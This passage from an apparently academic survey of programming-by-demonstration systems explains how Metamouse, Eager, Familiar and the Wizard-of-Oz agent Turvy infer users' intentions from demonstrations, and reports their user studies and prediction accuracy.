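Seeing the result helps the designer catch a wrong guess only if the guess changes the picture. The "Bold" label would appear in the same place whether Peridot attached it to the white rectangle or to the black one around it. But if the designer later widened the border between them, the white rectangle would shrink, and the label would move only if it was attached to that rectangle. Peridot normally hides the Lisp code and has no other display of the constraints, so a designer who doesn't program has no easy way to check which constraint she accepted. Myers and McDaniel also write that there was no way to edit the program, which seems too strong, since the designer can change the drawing and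 demonstrate a mouse action again.

One response is to ask only about the guesses that matter most. C32, a spreadsheet for writing constraints that belongs to the same family of tools as Gilt, does this. If the designer is setting one object's left edge and clicks near the right side of another object, C32 guesses that she means the second object's right edge and inserts the reference without asking. If she copies a formula for horizontal centring to an object's vertical position, C32 asks before replacing "left" with "top" and "width" with "height" throughout, because this is a bigger change.

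Another response is to infer less. Topaz, a later system that records scripts in a graphical editor, leaves almost all generalizing to the user, as SmallStar does. Its one built-in guess is that if a script creates an object and then changes it, each run should change the object it has just created. Myers and McDaniel say this guess is almost never wrong.

In their review of about a dozen systems built over fifteen years, Myers and McDaniel place Peridot between Topaz and Gamut, which infers more complex behaviour from several examples. Rules like Peridot's are easy to write, and users may eventually learn them well enough to predict what the system will do. But the rules can produce only a fixed set of behaviours, and some critics argue that a menu could offer those without any guessing. More inference allows more complex programs, but once a system shows a little intelligence, people may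 expect it to infer as much as another person would. Myers and McDaniel leave open how much inference is best.

Pursuit and Marquise provide more evidence about how to show people what a system has inferred. Pursuit, which automates work with files, shows each step as two pictures, like panels in a comic strip, of the files before and after the operation. Users can correct an inference in these pictures when Pursuit makes it, or edit the program later. In user studies, people created correct programs more easily with the pictures than with an equivalent text. Marquise, a system for creating drawing editors, instead describes the program in English sentences, with buttons for the parts that can change. The sentences were hard to write clearly, and users often couldn't tell which button to press when they wanted to make a significant change.

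## Metamouse: separating intended contacts from accidental ones

Peridot guesses well partly because menus and property sheets allow few sensible arrangements. Metamouse, whose first version dates from 1988, automates repetitive editing in a drawing program, where boxes and lines can go anywhere. Maulsby and Witten explain in *An Instructible Agent for Programming by Demonstration* that checking the whole screen for spatial relations would require too many tests and leave too many possible interpretations. Metamouse therefore ignores most relations and checks which objects touch.

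The user teaches a turtle called Basil, an icon that moves to the place of each edit. A one-page manual, written as Basil's biography, explains that the turtle works by touch. To express any other relation, the user has to draw something that turns it into a contact. For example, she can space boxes evenly by drawing a line as long as the gap and putting each box against its end.

*Teaching a Mouse How to Draw* (Maulsby and Witten, 1989) illustrates why such constructions help, using the task of moving several objects so that their centres are all the same distance from a point. If the user judges the distance by eye, the system has to discover that the final positions are equally far from the point, and finding numerical relations like this is very difficult in general. Instead, she can draw a line from each object to the point and rotate a ruler around the point. Each object then moves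 along its line until its centre touches the end of the ruler. The system only has to detect that contact, and the user is less likely to misplace an object.

### Rules for the teacher

The design depends on the user teaching well, and Maulsby and Witten turned to Kurt VanLehn's research on how children learn arithmetic for guidance on what that involves. VanLehn (1985) argues in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that felicity conditions, which are unspoken conventions between teachers and pupils, make it practical to learn a procedure from examples. One of these conventions is to show all the work. When textbooks introduce the addition of three numbers, they usually provide a space to write the sum of the first two. A later lesson, often titled something like "A shorter way to add", leaves out that space.

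Lessons can be ambiguous in the same way as recordings. The textbooks in VanLehn's sample introduced borrowing with only two-column problems. In 65 − 19, the pupil borrows from the tens column, which is both the next column to the left and the leftmost column. VanLehn theorizes that pupils remember both descriptions and get stuck on a problem such as 365 − 109, where they refer to different columns. Some then keep the wrong description, borrow from the hundreds and get 166 instead of 256. Six of 375 pupils with systematic errors made this mistake.

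Maulsby and Witten adapted four conditions for people teaching Basil: correctness, show work, focus activity and no invisible objects. The last means that the user has to draw any distance or alignment that matters.

VanLehn's "focus activity" condition limits a lesson to one new branch of a procedure. In their 1989 paper, Maulsby and Witten changed this to require that the user stick to one method, because Metamouse records every action and would treat a change of method as part of the procedure.

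They had already seen how often people break such rules. When they recorded people doing seven or eight tasks in MacDraw, a commercial drawing program, they found an "alarming amount of extraneous activity". People made slips and undid them, tried things out on copies, switched methods halfway and moved objects around while thinking. With one exception, uncoached novices used few if any constructions and measured by eye instead. Even coached novices needed advice throughout.

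Metamouse tries to correct these habits while the user teaches. When an action ends without a contact, the system prompts her to explain the position. She can answer that the position is constant, that she will choose it on each run, or that she forgot to draw a construction. Metamouse also predicts her next action as soon as it can, so she sees errors early and has less opportunity to vary her method. She can tell Basil to ignore her while she experiments.

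### Sorting a bar chart

In Maulsby and Witten's main example, a user has copied a bar chart into the drawing program and wants the bars to increase in height from left to right. All the bars stand on the same baseline. She first draws a short line, the spacer, to set the gap between bars. She then draws a horizontal sweep line below the chart, which she will drag upwards to the top of each bar in turn. The sweep line reaches the top of the shortest bar first, so the order of contacts gives the order of heights.

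The ends of these lines touch nothing, so Metamouse guesses that the user will choose their positions on every run. This is right for the spacer, but the user replies that the sweep line should always start in the same place.

She then drags the sweep line up to the top of the shortest bar. Metamouse handles this action, like every other, in six steps:

1. It records the action and its results.
2. It replaces particular objects with variables.
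3. It decides which contacts are constraints.
4. It compares the action with earlier ones.
5. It updates its rules for what to do next.
6. It predicts the next action if it can.

The record contains the command (a drag), the position of the sweep line, the distance and rough direction of its movement, and every contact between the line and other objects. The line crosses four bars and touches each at two points, so there are eight contacts. Metamouse has a strong feature bias, so it doesn't record how far apart the bars are or whether one bar touches another.

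To replace the objects with variables, Metamouse checks whether each one has already appeared in the lesson. The sweep line has, so the program keeps using the same line. The bars are new, so Metamouse assumes that the program should look for a bar each time. The data description for the shortest bar becomes, roughly, "a box above the line's last position that this step has not already touched". The condition that the box is untouched prevents the program from picking the same bar forever.

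### Which contacts matter

The user meant only one of the four bars. Metamouse separates intended contacts from accidental ones by giving each contact one of eight levels of significance. The level depends on whether the action caused the contact or the objects were already touching, how much freedom the contact leaves, and whether earlier steps had determined which objects were involved.

The amount of freedom depends on which parts touch. A corner against a corner leaves no freedom, because the two can meet in only one place. A corner against an edge leaves one degree of freedom, since the corner can slide along the edge. Two crossing edges leave two. For example, the sweep line can cross the side of a tall bar at many heights, so that contact does little to determine where the line should stop. The line meets the top corners of the shortest bar at only one height, although it can still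 slide left or right.

Suppose the bars are 80, 40, 95 and 110 pixels high, from left to right. The user stops the sweep line at 40 pixels, the top of the second bar. Because the first bar is twice as tall, the line also passes through the midpoints of its sides. Metamouse treats midpoints as special points, like corners, so it rates these contacts just as highly.

| Contact | Did the action cause it? | Degrees of freedom | Were the objects already determined? | Rating |
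|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep line and top corners of the 40-pixel bar | yes | 1 | the line only | constraint |
| Sweep line and side midpoints of the 80-pixel bar | yes | 1 | the line only | constraint, by coincidence |
| Sweep line and sides of the two tallest bars | yes | 2 | the line only | incidental |
| Chosen bar and spacer, in a later step | yes | 0 | both | "determining", the highest level |

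Metamouse turns the highest-rated contacts in an action into constraints and ignores the rest. It marks each constraint on the drawing with a black tack and each incidental contact with a white one. When the user clicks the two black tacks on the 80-pixel bar, they turn white. If no contact has any significance, or the user rejects them all, Metamouse uses the absolute position.

The rating is a reasonable guide to intention, for the same reason that Peridot tries stricter rules first. But an exact match can still happen by chance, and a single action isn't enough to tell whether the user intended it.

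If the user had missed the two black tacks, the program would have required a pair of bars, one twice as tall as the other, every time it moved the sweep line. These four bars contain no other such pair. Metamouse would have sorted the shortest bar and then had nothing to do. The user would have had to work out why from the tacks.

Tacks take less effort than Peridot's questions, because the user sees all the guesses at once and acts only on the wrong ones. But as with Gilt's "Try Again" button, a guess stands unless the user changes it. Metamouse can also make an incidental contact a constraint later, if the object involved proves relevant to a subsequent step. Maulsby and Witten call it a weakness that Metamouse doesn't notify the user of this change, since it may override her own choice.

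The direction of the drag also becomes a constraint, because the program has to search for a bar. Metamouse has now learned from a single example to move the sweep line upwards and stop at the top of the first bar it has not used before.

### Predicting the next step

Metamouse now compares the generalized action with those already in the lesson. None of them was a drag, so it stores this one as a new type, which Maulsby and Witten call DragToBoxTop for the sake of explanation. The user moves the shortest bar to the spacer, then moves the spacer to the other side of the bar, ready for the next one. When she selects the sweep line again, this matches an earlier action, so Metamouse infers that she has started a loop.

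Metamouse represents the procedure as production rules. The left side of each rule is its context, one or more actions that have just happened, and the right side is the action to predict. After the user selects the sweep line for the second time, the rules for the loop are:

```text
R4   SelectSweepline  ->  DragToBoxTop
R5   DragToBoxTop     ->  SelectBox
R6   SelectBox        ->  DragBox
R7   DragBox          ->  SelectSpacer
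R8   SelectSpacer     ->  DragSpacer
R9   DragSpacer       ->  SelectSweepline
```

Rule R4 predicts that the sweep line will move to another bar top. Metamouse searches for a bar and a position that satisfy all the constraints together. It stops at 80 pixels, the height of the next shortest bar, and prompts the user to approve the step. She approves each step as Metamouse sorts the other three bars. When no bars remain above the line, it can't find a solution for DragToBoxTop, so it ends the loop and prompts her to demonstrate what comes next.

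She deletes the sweep line and then selects the spacer so that she can delete it too. But R8 predicts that after someone selects the spacer, the spacer should move to the other side of a bar. The same context now leads to two different actions. Metamouse resolves the conflict by specializing a rule, which means making its context longer:

```text
R10  DragToBoxTop fails     ->  DeleteSweepline
R11  DeleteSweepline        ->  SelectSpacer
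R8   DragBox, SelectSpacer  ->  DragSpacer
R12  SelectSpacer           ->  DeleteSpacer
```

R8 now applies only if the user or Metamouse has just dragged a bar. R12's context also matches then, so the scheme works only if the longer context takes precedence.

Metamouse first tries to lengthen the older rule's context, and only as far as necessary. If the new context would not cover all the earlier cases, it lengthens the new rule's context instead. Suppose the user had enlarged a bar instead of dragging it before she selected the spacer on one pass. "DragBox, SelectSpacer" would not match that pass, so Metamouse would leave R8 unchanged and make R12 depend on DeleteSweepline followed by SelectSpacer. Some context can always separate the two rules, because Metamouse can use the whole history of the lesson if necessary.

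The same thing happens when the user rejects a prediction and demonstrates something else. She doesn't have to answer the difficult question of whether the predicted action was a mistake or belongs to another branch, but a mistaken rule may remain, with a longer context, and cause errors again later.

The branches also differ from those in Tinker, where the user supplies a test. Metamouse branches according to which actions have just happened and whether it can satisfy the next action's constraints. It has no separate way to represent a condition that must hold before an action.

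### One example for constraints, several for loops

Metamouse uses explanation-based learning for constraints and similarity-based learning for loops and branches. It chooses the constraints from a single action, using its rules about contacts as prior knowledge. The user also contributes to the explanation, because she uses the sweep line to show why she picked a particular bar.

Metamouse learns loops and branches by treating demonstrations as positive examples and rejected predictions as negative ones. The user can reject a prediction with one click, so Metamouse largely avoids the difficulty of demonstrating what a program should not do.

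Because of this division, Metamouse cannot correct its constraints by comparing examples. If its rules misclassify a contact in one demonstration, they may misclassify it in the next one too. Metamouse generalizes only direction across examples, so if the user moves one box to the right and the next one to the left, it can learn that either direction is allowed.

Metamouse also treats two actions as the same only if they use the same command and have matching constraints and variables. In a pilot project, Maulsby and Witten tried accepting partial matches, but this produced too many false predictions. Eager, the subject of the next section, matches actions more loosely but waits for more repetition before it predicts.

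An early version performed well on recordings from users of the drawing program. The 1989 paper by Maulsby and Witten reports how many steps Metamouse predicted correctly in three tasks:

| Task | First recording | Second recording |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing boxes evenly along a line | 12 of 35 | 27 of 27 |
| Reconnecting a polygon after moving one of its edges | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Aligning boxes to a slanting line | 8 of 20 | 24 of 24 |

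Metamouse made five wrong predictions in the first recording of the spacing task. In a variant of the polygon task, where the user moved one end of a line instead of the whole line, it predicted only one of four steps correctly and made two wrong predictions. It then performed the remaining polygon recordings without error.

These results show that the rules can capture a procedure when the recording contains suitable contacts. But the results come from only three tasks, and they don't show whether new users can invent the constructions that produce such contacts.

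### Seven people try to teach Basil

Maulsby and Witten tested this with a graphic designer, three programmers and three geologists. The geologists had never used a drawing program, but years of contour mapping had made them good at aligning and spacing objects by eye. Everyone read the one-page manual and attempted the same six tasks.

| Task | What the user had to do | Constructions |
|---|---|---|
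| Squeeze and align | Resize one box in each group and move another so that all align at the bottom | none |
| Pancaker | Make the boxes in each group the same height | none |
| Picket fence | Space boxes evenly along a baseline | a spacer |
| Sort by height | Put boxes in order of height, evenly spaced | a spacer and preferably a sweep line |
| Stairway | Align the lower right corners of boxes to a line | a guideline |
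| Organization chart | Align connected boxes and reattach their lines | a guideline |

Maulsby and Witten planned for each person to do each task at least three times, first without Basil, then with Basil, and then without Basil again. Comparing the last two runs would give the manual method the benefit of practice. But they stopped after four pilot participants and three in the main experiment, because they found the evidence that Metamouse needed improvement "quite overwhelming". They learned more from what people said and did than from the timings.

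Most participants expected Basil to detect equal spacing and aligned edges, although the manual explained that it couldn't. They understood the problem as soon as Basil failed on the picket fence. After that, all but one consistently anticipated that they would need to draw something. Participants could therefore learn the idea of making a relation visible, at least for simple relations.

Participants readily drew lines for alignment, and with more thought they drew boxes as spacers. Some drew tools that only hinted at what they wanted. One person put a horizontal line through all the boxes to suggest horizontal spacing, but the line didn't set the size of any gap.

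Participants found it much harder to invent tools that had to move. Only one, a programmer, made a sweep line, and that was for the stairway, not for sorting. None of them believed that Basil knew about height. They thought they were supposed to express height through touch, which they considered impossible. Several said they would rather tell Basil about such properties in words.

Non-programmers generally gave better explanations of why their tools had failed than programmers, who tried to guess how the software worked.

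### Loops that failed to form

Participants were most confused when they repeated something and Basil didn't detect it. This happened because of how Metamouse chooses variables. If an object has appeared earlier in the lesson, Metamouse assumes the user means that particular object. It looks for other objects of the same kind only when the user introduces a new one.

This rule works for the bar chart, where the sweep line stays the same and each bar is new. It fails when a task takes more than one pass over the same objects. For example, if the bars do not yet share a baseline, the user might align them all and then sort them. By the time she starts sorting, Metamouse has already encountered every bar, so when she moves one, it infers that she wants that same bar again, not the next in order. She therefore has to teach aligning and sorting as separate tasks.

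People often work in passes like this. In the organization chart, most would move all the boxes and then reattach all the lines. Basil could learn the task only if they moved one box, reattached its line and went on to the next. One participant guessed that Basil "cannot remember which parts go with which", but the missing loops generally baffled people, because they assumed that Basil could repeat an action for all objects of the same type, or for all objects touching a particular one.

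The restriction could also cause problems for a user who followed the manual. One geologist invented a useful wedge-shaped tool, but its line crossed most of the boxes when the geologist first drew it. Although this contact had nothing to do with choosing a box, Metamouse then treated those boxes as familiar. That changed how it interpreted every later selection, and it could no longer learn to select the boxes one after another.

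Participants also tended to select the nearest object next, even when this broke the order Basil was trying to learn. In the stairway task, some started with the rightmost box and then picked the one immediately above it. They still assumed Basil would work through the whole set in order.

No participant objected to Basil predicting early, and few objected to its mistakes, but participants did complain when it failed to predict. Metamouse's strict matching avoids false predictions but misses some repetitions, so these complaints make it look less attractive. However, the participants were struggling to invent constructions at the time, and Maulsby and Witten suspect this made wrong predictions seem unimportant.

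### What Maulsby and Witten concluded

The study is too small to estimate how many people could learn to use Metamouse. The program often crashed, and participants had less than ten minutes' experience before they reached the two hardest tasks. More training might have helped them think of sweep lines, which the manual illustrated, but the program's restriction on loops would still affect any user who works in several passes.

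Maulsby and Witten concluded that constructions are useful but "should not be the sole basis of teaching", because few people have strong intuitions about them. They wanted a system to infer spatial relations from several examples, provide tools for teaching and accept spoken or written instructions. Most participants likewise said they would use an agent like Basil if it could learn from its mistakes and take direct verbal instructions. They expected it to learn from one example and keep improving as it saw more.

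*Metamouse on Trial* (1991), the report on the usability study, also criticizes the turtle metaphor. It finds that the rules for loops were inadequate and that the metaphor did not make them clear. A short-sighted turtle gives people a reason to draw a spacer, but nothing about it suggests that a box becomes harder to select once touched. The report proposes that the system represent sets of objects explicitly and generalize over several examples.

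Maulsby and Witten also regretted how many bugs participants encountered in the 11,000-line program. For their next agent, Turvy, they tested the teaching methods with a simulation before writing the software.

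## Eager: predicting the next action

Allen Cypher built Eager at Apple for HyperCard, a program in which people make stacks of cards that hold text and buttons. Unlike Metamouse, Eager doesn't require the user to start a lesson, answer questions about contacts or approve each predicted step. It is always on, and it compares each action with the ones before it. When it finds a repetition, a cat icon appears on the screen. From then on, Eager turns the next button, menu item or piece of text green before the user selects it.

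Cypher (1991) calls this technique anticipation. The user never has to answer a question. If she does what the green highlighting predicts, Eager treats her action as confirmation. If she does anything else, Eager rejects the pattern and looks for another that also fits the new action. Once she is satisfied with the predictions, she clicks the cat, and Eager writes and runs a program that completes the task.

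People tended to answer "yes" to Peridot's explicit questions whatever the guess was, but Eager gets its evidence from work the user would have done anyway. Checking a guess wastes no effort, because each step she performs advances the task even if the guess is wrong. After she selects buttons 1 and 2, Eager highlights button 3 instead of displaying the rule "select button i". Cypher hoped people would recognize a single concrete case more easily than an abstract rule.

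### Making a list of messages

Cypher's chapter *Eager*, in *Watch What I Do*, describes a user who wants a numbered list of the subjects of her messages, each of which is on its own card. She copies the first message's subject, goes to her list, types "1. " and pastes. She does the same for the second message with "2. ". When she moves on to the third message, the cat appears and that message's subject turns green.

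She copies this subject too. Eager correctly predicts that she will type "3. ", paste, and go to the fourth message. She then clicks the cat and chooses "Finish The Task".

The hard part is working out which words to copy. The user first selected words 2 to 3 of a line ("Trial info") and then words 2 to 5 of the same line on the next card ("Some more good ideas"). A macro recorder that always copied words 2 to 3 would shorten the second subject to "Some more". HyperCard also sends Eager the number of words in each line, which is three for the first message and five for the second. Both selections run from the second word to the last, and Eager uses this description for the third message.

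Other descriptions also fit. The selections end at words 3 and 5, so the next one could end at word 7, and Eager does test for such sequences. If the third line has four words, "second word to last word" selects words 2 to 4, but the numerical sequence would end at a word that doesn't exist. Cypher doesn't explain how Eager ranks these two descriptions, but Eager evidently chooses the one based on the end of the line. It can use "last word" as a feature only because HyperCard supplies the word counts.

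### How Eager finds a loop

HyperCard reports the user's actions in terms of its own objects. For example, it reports that she clicked the button named "Phone", not just that she clicked at position (28, 142). When a new event arrives, Eager searches the history for a similar one. Two events are similar if they use the same type of command and their objects fit a regular pattern.

In the message example, the second Copy command is similar to the first, so Eager assumes that it begins a new pass through a loop and that everything between the two commands belongs to the first pass. It then compares each new event with its counterpart in the first pass. In both passes, the user goes to the list, types a number ("1. " the first time and "2. " the second), and pastes. Since every pair of events fits a pattern, Eager concludes that it has found a loop.

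For whole numbers, Eager looks for constants, consecutive numbers and other sequences with equal steps. It can also allow some error. Suppose a user places three buttons by eye at 50, 72 and 91 pixels. The gaps are 22 and 19, so an exact test would fail. But the formula 20i + 30 gives 50, 70 and 90, all within 2 pixels of the user's positions. Eager accepts errors of up to 4 pixels for HyperCard button positions.

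Eager divides text into runs of letters, digits, punctuation and spaces, and looks for a pattern in each part. From "1. " to "2. ", for example, the number increases by one while the full stop and space stay the same. Eager can also recognize alphabetical order, changes in capitalization, days of the week and Roman numerals. If the user replaces some text, Eager compares the new text with the text it replaced and with the new text from earlier passes.

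People rarely repeat a task in exactly the same way, so Eager ignores some differences. HyperCard has several commands for moving between cards, and Eager compares only where the user ends up or how many cards she has moved. If she goes one card too far and comes back, Eager still detects the pattern. If she selects the wrong words and then the right ones, Eager deletes the first selection from its history.

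### Which feature Eager tries first

An object can fit a pattern in more than one way. The developer of each application lists the features that Eager should test and the order in which to test them. For HyperCard cards the list is:

```lisp
(OR cardNumber cardName cardID)
```

Eager first looks for a pattern in the card numbers. It tries the names only if the numbers have no pattern, and the internal IDs only if the names have none either.

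Suppose a stack contains four cards named Monday, Tuesday, Expenses and Wednesday, in that order, and the user copies the first two. The card numbers are 1 and 2, so the next card could be number 3, Expenses. The names are consecutive days, so the next card could also be Wednesday. Both readings fit the examples equally well, and Eager predicts Expenses only because the developer put numbers first in the list, ahead of cardName.

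The list is therefore a preference-ordering bias that decides every tie, but it doesn't rule out the second reading. If the user goes to Wednesday, the card numbers are 1, 2 and 4, which aren't evenly spaced, so Eager would turn to the names if its test for card numbers is exact. The list is also a feature bias, because Eager can't choose cards by anything that isn't on it, so it couldn't learn to copy every card that mentions Boston.

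Anticipation helps the user find a wrong guess only when the competing readings predict different actions. In another paper, Cypher (1991) describes a user who moves button 1 from (0, 21) to (80, 21) and button 2 from (16, 50) to (96, 50). He lists four possible generalizations, the last of which applies if the buttons are all named "Next Step". The table adds two possible starting positions for a third button with that name and shows where each generalization would put it:

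| Generalization | Third button starts at (32, 79) | Third button starts at (40, 79) |
|---|---|---|
| Move button i 80 pixels to the right | (112, 79) | (120, 79) |
| Move the button at (32, 79) 80 pixels to the right | (112, 79) | no button to move |
| Move button i right to position 80 + 16(i − 1) | (112, 79) | (112, 79) |
| Move every button named "Next Step" 80 pixels to the right | (112, 79) | (120, 79) |

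If the buttons are evenly staggered, all four generalizations move the third button to the same place, so the user would confirm Eager's prediction whichever one it had chosen. If a fourth button is out of line and she has already clicked the cat, the program may move that button to the wrong position.

### Seven people who had never heard of Eager

Cypher reports a study in which seven people, who were told nothing about Eager, each did three repetitive tasks in HyperCard. They completed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager found the pattern in all 17, even though people used different strategies and some varied their method between passes. For example, one person pressed "Next" repeatedly to reach the end of a stack and later switched to the "Last" command.

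Three people clicked the icon as soon as it appeared. Another three did several more steps by hand before clicking it, and their comments showed that they had worked out what the green highlighting meant. The seventh person never clicked it. This is good evidence that many people can discover how to use Eager without instruction. But the three who clicked immediately had not checked any predictions, so anticipation did not protect them from a wrong guess.

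The most striking result, according to Cypher, was that all the participants were uncomfortable about giving up control when Eager took over. He changed the design in response to this and several smaller problems:

| Problem in the study | Change to Eager |
|---|---|
| People disliked giving up control | Eager saves a copy of any stack it is about to change, and a stepping mode pauses for approval before each action |
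| The icon sometimes appeared after a trivial pattern | It waits for two complete passes, or three if the pattern is very simple |
| Some people didn't connect the icon with the highlighting | The icon is green as well |
| The original icon, a seated man who clapped at correct predictions, confused people | A cat replaced the man, and its paw moves the mouse when Eager takes over |
| Some people didn't notice the icon | The cat is animated when it first appears |

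The stepping mode brings back some of the explicit approval that Eager was meant to avoid, although only for users who want it.

Cypher planned further studies to test whether these changes worked. In both the 1991 paper and the 1993 chapter, he also announced a field study of regular use. It would measure how often people do tasks that Eager can automate, how often its programs differ from what the user wanted, and how users react when this happens. It would also show whether experienced users keep clicking the icon without checking the predictions.

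He probably never published the field study. His web page about Eager labels two publications as user studies, a 1989 technical report and a 1994 magazine article on evaluation in product development. It doesn't list a field study, although he could have reported some results under another title. The published evidence for Eager therefore comes mainly from people using it for the first time, on tasks someone else had chosen.

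### Where the loop ends

Eager shows the user the next action it predicts, but not when it will stop. Cypher imagines a user who wants to delete all the documents in a folder, but the system deletes every document on the disk. Its predictions would match what she wanted until the folder was empty, and by then she might have let the program take over.

Eager deals with this by stopping at the end of the smallest structure that contains the objects. Its knowledge base records that cards are parts of stacks, so a loop over cards ends at the last card in the stack. A loop that creates buttons in a column ends at the bottom of the card. This rule is cautious, but it can still continue past the point the user intended. If she wanted only the first ten messages, Eager would list the whole stack unless she stopped it. Cypher suggests that Eager could ask whether to continue to the next level, such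 as from one folder to the rest of the disk.

Anticipation also can't show a condition that hasn't yet affected the next action, and Eager doesn't learn conditions. If a user lists only some of her messages, the cards she visits may have no regular pattern. Eager would then treat her task as non-repetitive.

Eager can't leave the steps that need judgement to the user and automate the rest of the task. Cypher's example is deleting the names of people who are no longer friends, where the user has to choose each name herself. Eager also can't handle loops inside loops, or repetitions spread out over time, such as inserting the date at the start of every letter.

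Cypher argues that these limits are partly responsible for Eager's success. If Eager allowed conditions and personal choices, an action that broke the pattern could be a branch or a choice, so it would no longer be clear evidence that the pattern was wrong. Metamouse can learn branches, but it needs the user's explicit answers. Within its limits, Eager handles almost all of HyperCard's commands.

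### Familiar adds explanations

Gordon Paynter developed Familiar at the University of Waikato to extend Eager's approach to ordinary Macintosh programs. In *Automating iterative tasks with programming by demonstration*, Paynter (2000) criticizes Eager for not explaining its predictions and not tolerating mistakes in a demonstration. The second criticism is a little too strong, because Eager ignores wrong turns between cards, though one extra command of another kind can stop it from matching the repeated steps.

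Eager also required 5,000 lines of changes to HyperCard. Familiar uses AppleScript, Apple's scripting language, to record and control programs without changing them, but as a result it lacks Eager's green highlighting. The user starts recording from a menu, and a separate window lists the actions Familiar predicts for the whole next pass, as commands such as "select file 'apple'". She can run the pass once or enter the number of times to repeat it.

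Paynter and Witten's *Domain-Independent Programming by Demonstration in Existing Applications* illustrates the explanations with a user sorting files into two folders. She creates a folder for word-processor files and moves two files into it, then creates a folder for spreadsheets and moves one file there. Familiar at first predicts that every pass will include creating another "spreadsheets" folder. She clicks "Change Cycle", and Familiar proposes the next most likely pattern, selecting a file and moving it.

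This works for the next file, a spreadsheet, but Familiar then predicts that a word-processor file called "Corrections" will go into the same folder. When the user points at the folder's name, she reads in a help balloon that Familiar is treating the destination as a constant and that she can change this by giving another example. She moves "Corrections" to the correct folder herself.

Familiar now predicts which file comes next but leaves its destination blank. The balloon shows that the destination depends on the kind of file. When the user lets Familiar select the file, a spreadsheet, it fills in "spreadsheets" as the destination. She can now see that the program's answer was right and which feature it used. She asks for 1,000 repetitions, but Familiar stops after 135 because no files are left.

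Familiar has therefore learned a condition, which Eager could not do, but the condition only changes where a file goes. Familiar can't learn a loop that needs different steps on different passes. It also doesn't infer where a loop should end, so it stops after the number of passes the user entered, or when it can't carry out the next step.

### Ignoring mistakes

Familiar has two methods for finding loops. The first looks for exact repetitions of the same types of command, as Eager does. The second allows for stray actions. It treats the most recent command as the end of a pass through the loop, divides the recording wherever that type of command occurs, and looks for the steps that all the passes share.

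In one recording from Paynter's user study, a participant converted image files from one format to another with a program called GIFConverter. The recording divides as follows:

```text
First pass:    activate Finder, select, open, select, open,
               activate GIFConverter, save, activate Finder, delete

Second pass:   select, open, activate GIFConverter, save,
               activate Finder, move window, delete

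Shared steps:  select, open, activate GIFConverter, save,
               activate Finder, delete
```

The extra actions at the start of the first pass only set up the task, and the participant moved the window once to get a better view. Familiar correctly leaves both out of the loop. But Paynter notes that Familiar's interface is unsuitable for tasks in which the user has to do some steps herself, because it treats those deliberate steps as noise too.

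### Learning how to break ties

Familiar also has to choose between predictions. After someone moves "plum" and then "peach", the next file could be "peach" again or another file from the same folder. Paynter first ranked the types of pattern in a fixed order, which he calls "rather arbitrary". He later replaced this order with rules that a machine-learning program derived from training tasks. These rules take into account how often a type of prediction has been right so far and how many other predictions agree with it.

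He compared the methods on recordings from ten people. In 7,455 cases, Familiar had at least one correct prediction available. In 4,381 of these, every available prediction was correct, so no method could fail. The remaining 3,074 cases show how well each method chose:

| Way of choosing | Correct choices out of 3,074 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,555 | 51% |
| Fixed order of pattern types | 2,411 | 78% |
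| Longest recent run of correct predictions | 2,868 | 93% |
| Learned rules | 3,019 | 98% |
| Learned rules, updated after each action | 3,049 | 99% |

The last result comes from a simulation that Paynter ran on the same recordings. The updated rules did better partly because the unchanging ones sometimes repeated a wrong prediction after the user had corrected it.

These results suggest that a system should consider how its predictions have performed rather than rely only on a fixed order. They don't show that Eager's order was equally poor, since Eager ranked features that HyperCard's developers had chosen for each kind of object. All the test recordings came from two tasks, so the learned rules might do less well on others.

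### When people chose to use Familiar

The ten participants were students or recent graduates. One task was to copy a printed calendar into a spreadsheet, and the other was to download, convert and upload 63 images. When Paynter didn't let them select several items at once, everyone who attempted the tasks chose to use Familiar and automated repetitive work with it.

Participants were less interested in Familiar when they could use any method. All eight people who did or described the calendar task used multiple selection, and only three also tried Familiar. All nine used Familiar for the images, but one step could not be automated any other way. Apart from that step and the ones next to it, they used multiple selection for 19 steps and Familiar for one. Two experienced participants said the existing tools were better, partly because they could see where the repetition would end.

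Some Eager users had complained of losing control, but nobody in Paynter's study of Familiar did. Paynter thinks this was because they had chosen to delegate a tedious job. He had also let them get used to the applications before introducing Familiar, so we can't tell from the study which difference mattered.

One participant accepted a wrong prediction and made a program that uploaded the same image about sixty times instead of each image once. He was inexperienced and in a hurry, and he didn't check the result. Familiar would have stopped when it ran out of files, but the program kept using the same one. After the study, Paynter added explanations of Familiar's predictions. A balloon showing that the file was a constant might have alerted the participant, but Paynter did not test whether the explanations prevent such errors.

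Paynter also examined 17 repetitive tasks he had collected from users, published research and other sources. Familiar could automate five of them with the software then available. It could have learned another, Cypher's list of message subjects, but Paynter found no Macintosh email program that recorded the necessary actions.

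## Turvy, Gamut and Sugilite: adding hints and speech

Eager and Familiar learn from what the user does, so they have to infer why. Most of the people who taught Metamouse wanted to give the reason in words. Maulsby's next experiment, described in *The Turvy Experience*, let users do this with an agent called Turvy, which watches demonstrations, listens to spoken hints and asks questions.

Turvy was a simulated agent. In the 1990 experiment, a researcher played its part from behind a screen, using a second keyboard and mouse connected to the user's Macintosh. This kind of simulation, known as a Wizard of Oz experiment, requires few resources, and it let Maulsby find out how people wanted to teach before he chose a set of commands. He had first tried giving a user menus of commands, but the user misunderstood them.

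### What Turvy could understand

The researcher followed rules about what knowledge Turvy had and what it could infer. Turvy recognized punctuation, formatting, capital letters and the boundaries of words, lines and paragraphs. People had to teach it to edit bibliographies, but it had no built-in knowledge of them, so they had to describe a surname as, for example, the word before a colon. Turvy picked only keywords out of speech. From "I want you to find surnames that come before a colon", it would take "find", "before" and "colon".

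After one example, Turvy forms a pattern that would select the same text again. Suppose the user selects "Agre" in an entry that begins "Philip E. Agre: The dynamic structure of everyday life". The pattern "a word" would select "Philip" instead, so Turvy looks at the neighbouring text and adds the colon and the italics that follow the name. Later examples make the pattern more general or more specific.

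A hint changed which features Turvy tried first. If the user mentioned italics, Turvy added italics to the pattern and kept them there when it generalized, unless the user said otherwise. The hint was in effect a bias for that one task. Turvy always required a demonstration along with the hint.

### Teaching Turvy to find a surname

In one task, people had to put a heading such as "[Agre 88]" above each entry, using the first author's surname and the last two digits of the year. A participant called Kate did the first entry by hand, and Turvy then tried the others. These are three of the mistakes it made with surnames:

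| Start of the entry | Turvy selected | Kate's hint | Turvy's new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| D. Angluin, C. H. Smith: | Smith | "the first author", then "before the comma" | The word before the first comma or colon |
| Michalski R. S., J. G. Carbonell | S. | "the very first word" | The same, skipping back over words that end in a full stop |
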